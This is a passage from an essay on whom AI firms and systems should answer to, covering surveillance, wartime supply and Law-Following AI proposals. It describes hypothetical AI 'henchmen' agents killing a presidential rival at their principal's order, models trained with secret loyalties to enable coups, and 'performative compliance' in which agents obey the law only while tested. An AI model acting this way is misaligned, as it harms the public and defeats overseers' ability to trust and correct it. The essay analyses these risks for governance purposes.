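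According to Gizmodo, Luckey cited President Truman's order taking over the railroads as a precedent. Truman took them over in 1950, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike, using a 1916 law that let the government take control of transport in wartime. The companies got their railroads back in 1952. That same year he tried to seize the steel mills without such a law, and the Supreme Court stopped him. The two cases support state control when Congress has authorised it, and count against a president taking what he thinks the country needs without that authority.

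Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes several milder proposals that have gained attention. Publicly held non-voting shares would give citizens part of the profits but no control over how companies use AI, so they would not address Luckey's or Smith's concerns. A golden share would give the government a veto, which is closer to what both of them want. Kim's own model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that grew out of a dam and factories the government began building during the First World War. Public computing centres and publicly owned models for defence would give the state its own supplier, so a private company's refusal would matter much less. The government could do this without taking anyone's property, and it would be useful even if AI remained a normal technology.

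Smith's argument leaves open who within the state should control the AI. A president with sole control of an obedient superintelligence would have as few rivals as Smith's emperor, and a state monopoly on force would not reassure citizens if one person held it. In 1946, Congress put atomic energy under public control by statute and assigned it to a civilian commission. The Cato Institute finds nothing comparable for AI in 2026. No law specifies which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments or what counts as breaking them, and the executive can impose heavy sanctions without publishing its reasons.

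## What democratic alignment requires and how much priority it deserves

Democratic alignment means that AI firms and systems answer to the lawful authority of an accountable state, but the parts of a state often disagree. In the dispute over Claude, the secretary of war demanded a contract clause that no statute required, and two federal courts then reached opposite results. Even a company that wanted to obey the government would have had to decide which part to obey.

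The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises the same problem for AI systems themselves in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He asks when a model should defer to its user, to the company that made it, to the law, or to its own sense of right and wrong. He expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and private companies within 20 years. He offers no evidence for that figure, but the question arises as soon as an agency lets an AI agent act without a person approving each step.

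### Five authorities

An AI firm could align itself with the current executive, the legislature, the law as courts read it, the constitution, or public opinion. The executive gives the clearest orders but may exceed its powers. The legislature has a better claim to make general rules but often hasn't made any. Courts settle what the law means, usually long after someone has had to act on it. The constitution limits all three, though people disagree about what it requires. Public opinion has no legal force, but elected officials are supposed to answer to it in the end.

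In a March 2026 poll for *The Economist*, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25 per cent thought the military should be able to use them however it wants, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026). Democrats favoured the companies by 64 to 10, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24. A company would therefore have kept its limits if it followed the public as a whole, but dropped them if it followed the president's party.

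The partisan gap suggests that many people were judging this president and this company rather than a general principle. Dwarkesh imagines a Democratic administration negotiating with Elon Musk, who reserves the right to cut off Starlink if he decides the military is using it in a war Congress hasn't authorised. Some of the people polled might then change sides.

Answers also depend on the choices that pollsters offer. When the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave people two options, 53 per cent said companies should be able to rule out uses such as domestic surveillance, and 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access (*2026 AI Public Opinion Memo*, 2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* also offered a compromise between the company and the military, which 23 per cent of voters chose, while 42 per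 cent sided with the company and 17 per cent with the military. Support is higher for the limits themselves than for letting companies set them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* found about three quarters in favour of such limits, though the group that ran the poll is an advocacy group. Congress could satisfy most of these people by writing the limits itself.

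### Surveillance with purchased data

Suppose a president orders an intelligence agency to buy location records, purchase histories and camera footage from commercial brokers, and to have an AI model compile a file on every adult in the country. The agency's lawyers find no statute that forbids this. The executive branch wants the model's supplier to help, and the supplier can't cite a law against it either.

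Congress's silence doesn't amount to approval. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before obtaining such data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it. The constitutional position is also less clear than Dwarkesh suggests when he writes that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a third party. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's past locations from the phone company. The case did not involve a purchase, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. In an ITIF poll, seven in ten people said that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment.

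AI would also do this work cheaply. Dwarkesh estimates that using it to watch America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 per camera. This assumes that a model analyses one frame every ten seconds, that each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units of text or image that a model processes), and that a million tokens cost 10 cents. He also assumes that the price will fall tenfold every year, which would reduce the total to $300 million within two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of getting access to the cameras, most of which are in private hands, and of acting on what the model detects. But cost would remain much of an obstacle only if the estimate were too low by a very large factor.

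He also gives a reason to distrust the word "lawful" in a contract. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected the phone records of nearly all Americans under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials argued that all the records were relevant because some might prove useful, and a secret court approved. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised it. A supplier that relied on the government's lawyers in 2010 would have helped run an unlawful programme for years.

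In this first case, democratic alignment allows the firm to decline to sell, because no law requires the sale, and to say why. The firm may not accept the contract and secretly make the system work badly, since that would replace the law with its own judgement while pretending to obey. Declining may achieve little, however. Dwarkesh expects that by 2028 a government will be able to use an open model good enough to describe a camera feed. A refusal can delay the programme and draw attention to it, but only a statute or a court ruling can forbid it.

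### An order to keep a president in office

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional president who is losing her 2032 re-election campaign and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. Although every authority except the executive tells them to refuse, the agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

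The agents in this story are what O'Keefe and colleagues call AI henchmen. A henchman is loyal to its principal, the person it works for, and considers the law only when breaking it might get the principal into trouble. It may still obey most laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. A law-following AI is also loyal to its principal, but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf.

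#### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

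An example with invented numbers illustrates how much protection might disappear. Suppose a plot needs 50 officials, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 50 go along is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI replaces 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is about 77 per cent. The 45 copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so together they provide only one chance of a refusal. If that chance is also 5 per cent, the plot gets past both the officials and the AI about 74 per cent of the time. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse 99 per cent of the time, the figure is under 1 per cent, and the country is safer than it was with 50 officials. Real plotters could rephrase the order or remove the model's safeguards. Still, the design of a few models could come to matter as much as the willingness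 of thousands of officials to refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against these three dangers. Developers would train models to refuse to help with coups, have several independent teams test whether the models refuse, and look for hidden loyalties. They would tell outsiders what their models can do and share the strongest capabilities with more than one institution. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, forbid officials to use government AI for partisan ends, and make sure no single person commands enough military AI to overthrow the state. Several of these measures would be useful even if no model ever became powerful enough for a coup. Sharing capabilities is harder to reconcile with nonproliferation, because each additional institution that holds a model gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse it.

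#### Designing agents to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. Officials who break the law risk prison or a lawsuit, but these threats don't deter an AI agent. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and deceived the medical staff in the same way, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, the staff did nothing wrong and the state may be immune.

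They therefore want the government to test whether an agent follows the law before giving it a job of this kind. Congress could also declare an agent's official acts void unless the agent had passed such a test. They are much less certain about requiring these tests of private companies. At a 2025 workshop, participants disagreed about whether lawsuits would keep private firms' agents in check, but few denied that lawsuits would deter AI government agents less than human ones (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

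Democratic alignment has to settle whose reading of the law an agent should follow. A president who wants to stay in office is more likely to order agents to seize ballots in a few disputed counties, with an opinion from her lawyers that this is legal, than to order a murder in plain words. American presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If agents must accept these interpretations, the president's lawyers can disable the safeguard by declaring an order legal. If agents may reject them, an elected official will be constrained by a developer's idea of the law.

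O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict what a court would decide. That would give the right answer in the ballot case if the law was reasonably clear. It wouldn't help with questions that never reach a court, and a single judge might change the behaviour of every government agent in the country overnight. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges could hear such cases. They concede that in a dictatorship, where the ruler writes the law, agents that follow it rigorously would be tools of repression.

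The first case also depends on how the law is interpreted. A judge who goes by the literal words of a privacy statute might allow the purchase of data that the statute doesn't mention, while a judge who goes by its purpose might not. The workshop's proceedings raise the question of which approach an agent should take. The developer has to choose, so an agent that seems to be neutrally obeying the law is partly following the developer's decision.

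A law-following AI also wouldn't reproduce every useful kind of human disobedience. Dwarkesh gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screens showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, though his instructions required it. An AI that rigorously followed its legal duties might have reported one. Dwarkesh concludes that AI needs a robust moral sense of its own, but admits that people disagree about which moral choices count as misalignment. Officials could handle situations like Petrov's more safely by keeping a person in charge of the few irreversible decisions.

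### A supplier that withdraws in wartime

A company might decide in the middle of a war that the military is misusing its model, and want to stop supplying it. Dwarkesh says that as defence secretary he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms, because an army can't give a private company a "kill switch" over technology it relies on.

What the company does matters a good deal. It might refuse to supply the next version, end the contract when its terms allow, or disable a system that soldiers are using that day. Disabling a system in use, unlike refusing to supply a future version, endangers people who had no part in the dispute and leaves no time for a court to hear it. Anthropic could not have disabled the models it had delivered, because it had no access to them, but a company that ran the model on its own servers could.

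In wartime, the executive branch would want the company to keep working with the military for as long as it was needed. If the company answers to the legislature, it must continue when a valid statute requires it, and may otherwise leave on the terms in its contract. The Defense Production Act gives the president some power to demand supplies, but it is less clear whether officials could use it to demand a version of a product that the company has never sold. In ITIF's survey, 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, and 35 per cent supported it.

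A fixed notice period would remove much of the problem. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he gave some of them six months to replace it. A contract could require the supplier to give the same notice and keep the existing system running until it ends. The military would also need a second supplier, as with Starlink. These terms would let a company act on its conscience without letting it decide the outcome of a battle.

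| If the firm or system answers to | Surveillance with purchased data | Order to keep a president in office | Withdrawal in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive | Help | Help | Keep supplying |
| The legislature | Free to help or decline until a statute settles it | Refuse | Stay if a statute requires it, otherwise follow the contract |
| The courts | Follow existing rulings, which leave purchases unsettled | Refuse, although a ruling may come too late | Obey any court order |
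| The constitution | Disputed | Refuse | Free to leave unless a valid law says otherwise |
| Public opinion | Probably refuse | Depends on the president's popularity | Unclear, since these polls asked about limits on use |

Obeying the executive gives a clear answer in every case, but in the second case that answer is disastrously wrong. Public opinion is also a poor guide there, because most voters may support a popular president's unlawful plan. The most defensible meaning of democratic alignment is therefore obedience to laws that an elected legislature has made and independent courts interpret, within constitutional limits. Executive orders deserve obedience when they rest on that authority. This definition doesn't settle the surveillance case, where the law has a gap, and it leaves firms free to refuse work that no law requires.

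### What developers tell their models

AI companies have already written their own rules about whom a model should obey. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell is its main author, Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it, and several Claude models contributed (Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's constitution*). Claude's highest priority under it is not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI. In practice, these efforts are mostly Anthropic's own decisions, such as whether to retrain a model or shut it down.

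According to the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain illegitimate power. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude may give weight to these checks even where the law doesn't require them. That would make it easier for Claude to refuse the lawful surveillance in the first case, but it also gives a company's judgement more influence over what officials can do.

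OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relied more on law and on an order of precedence among the people giving instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a version from early 2025 under which models had to "comply with applicable laws" and could not take illegal actions themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI added that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Both companies would therefore have their models refuse the order in the second case. In the first case, people could dispute what counts as mass surveillance under OpenAI's rule, while the outcome under Anthropic's approach depends on how Claude weighs several considerations.

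Neither approach helps if the document doesn't cover the model. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* takes this to mean that the constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military, and calls it "an extraordinary admission". That reading goes further than Anthropic's words, since a model that doesn't fully fit the document may still follow most of it. But the gap is real, because protection against illegitimate orders matters most in models that soldiers and intelligence officers use. Anthropic could close much of it by publishing the principles for those models, even if it kept their technical details secret.

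A critic writing for Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to write a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model. This kind of exercise gives a company better information about what people want, but those people can't enforce the result or vote the company out.

Dwarkesh prefers competition, an idea he takes from Amodei. Each company would write its own constitution, and users would choose the model whose principles suited them. He thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to prescribe the values of AI. Competition works well for someone choosing an assistant, but not for someone an agency wants to watch, because the agency chooses the model and would presumably pick the most obedient one. Besides freedom of choice for users, democratic alignment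 therefore requires legal rights for the people officials use AI on, and these rights must apply whichever model the officials have bought.

### Whether AGI itself needs a mandate

All these rules assume that companies will go on building more powerful AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal question this assumption in their 2024 essay "AGI and Democracy". They argue that the decision to pursue AGI also needs democratic authority, and that consulting people about how AGI should behave isn't enough after a few companies have already decided to build it.

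Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology can reply that nobody voted on whether to develop electricity or the internet. Societies let people experiment and then regulated what they did. If AGI is not a milestone, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it is also hard to say what the public would vote on, since each new model may be only slightly better than the last.

For those who take AGI seriously, the comparison with electricity fails because companies may be creating something that changes who holds power, perhaps irreversibly. People normally expect a say in such decisions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would provide one form of mandate by requiring companies to get a federal charter to build advanced AI. But an American law could give only Americans a say, and AGI would also affect people in other countries. Lazar and Pascal's argument is persuasive when applied to a deliberate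 attempt to build superintelligence, but much less so when applied to each improvement to a chatbot. A legislature would have to find a workable way to distinguish the two.

### How much priority under each view

If AGI is likely soon, both public authority over companies and limits on government become more important. "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies", a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock (not the Bullock who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*), Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, explains why. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Officials could use it to watch and control everyone, or it could make private groups too capable for the state to govern.

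A reform that guards against only one of these dangers can make the other worse. Thompson and Smith's arguments for public control address the second danger, but a president with sole command of obedient AGI would bring about the first. Bullock and his co-authors recommend technical safeguards, institutions in which people keep real oversight of AI, and rules that governments can adapt. A law that lets officials stop a company from releasing a model should also let the company appeal to a court, give Congress the evidence, and restrict what officials may do with the model themselves.

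Dwarkesh doubts that such a law would stay within its limits. He thinks AI safety advocates, Anthropic included, have been naive about regulation, because officials can stretch terms such as "autonomy risk". Officials might ban a model for refusing to help with surveillance and call the refusal a dangerous sign of independence. Wiblin answers this sort of criticism by saying that supporters of regulation have always cared about the terms on which government gets involved, and argue endlessly about the details. Dwarkesh's worry is a good reason to define the danger narrowly, as Anthropic's draft bill tries to do, and to have a judge make the decision. It is a weaker reason to have no law, since in 2026 officials used statutes that Congress had not written for AI.

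Dwarkesh's position also depends on his forecast that many companies will compete. He says that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private. His disagreement with Thompson and Smith is therefore partly about how concentrated AI will be.

On the normal-technology view, existing law and competition can meet most of the requirements of democratic alignment. Officials will remain mostly human for a long time, and some will refuse unlawful orders. Courts will have time to rule, the military can change suppliers, and a company that declines a contract won't threaten the state. Dwarkesh himself compares AI to industrialisation, which free societies managed by banning particular weapons and practices without taking over every factory. On this view, democratic alignment deserves about as much attention as other problems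 of government procurement and civil rights.

The exception is surveillance, which needs new law on either view. Models can already read and sort records well enough to make purchased data dangerous, and a warrant requirement would do little harm if AGI never arrived. It should come before more ambitious projects such as a public mandate for AGI or a national AI programme, whose value depends much more on the AGI forecast. Rules for AI agents that exercise government power should come next, while agencies still have few such agents and can change how they buy them.

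### Where technical alignment comes first

A law requiring agents to refuse illegal orders means little if developers can't make agents refuse them reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will follow its principal's intentions, let alone the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal half of their proposal easier than the technical half. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and breaks the law once oversight weakens.

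Technical alignment must therefore come first wherever an AI system could do serious harm before anyone could stop it. That includes weapons, agents with broad access to government networks, and AI that works on its own successors. Better engineering could answer Amodei's objection that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. But in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he also asked who would oversee a large army of drones if no human soldiers were deciding whom to shoot. More reliable drones would make that question more pressing, because commanders would have more reason to use them.

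Misaligned AI would also make a human coup more dangerous. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and would have few people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power from the plotters. Better technical alignment reduces this risk, but it also makes the AI a more reliable tool for them. Dwarkesh says successful alignment would look like "an army of extremely obedient employees".

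For that reason, legislators shouldn't wait for engineers to finish before writing rules about legitimate use. They can bar agencies from deploying an agent in a sensitive role until it passes tests of both kinds. An evaluator looking for a secret loyalty to a politician would use many of the same methods as one looking for an aim that nobody intended. Both need to know whether the model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching.
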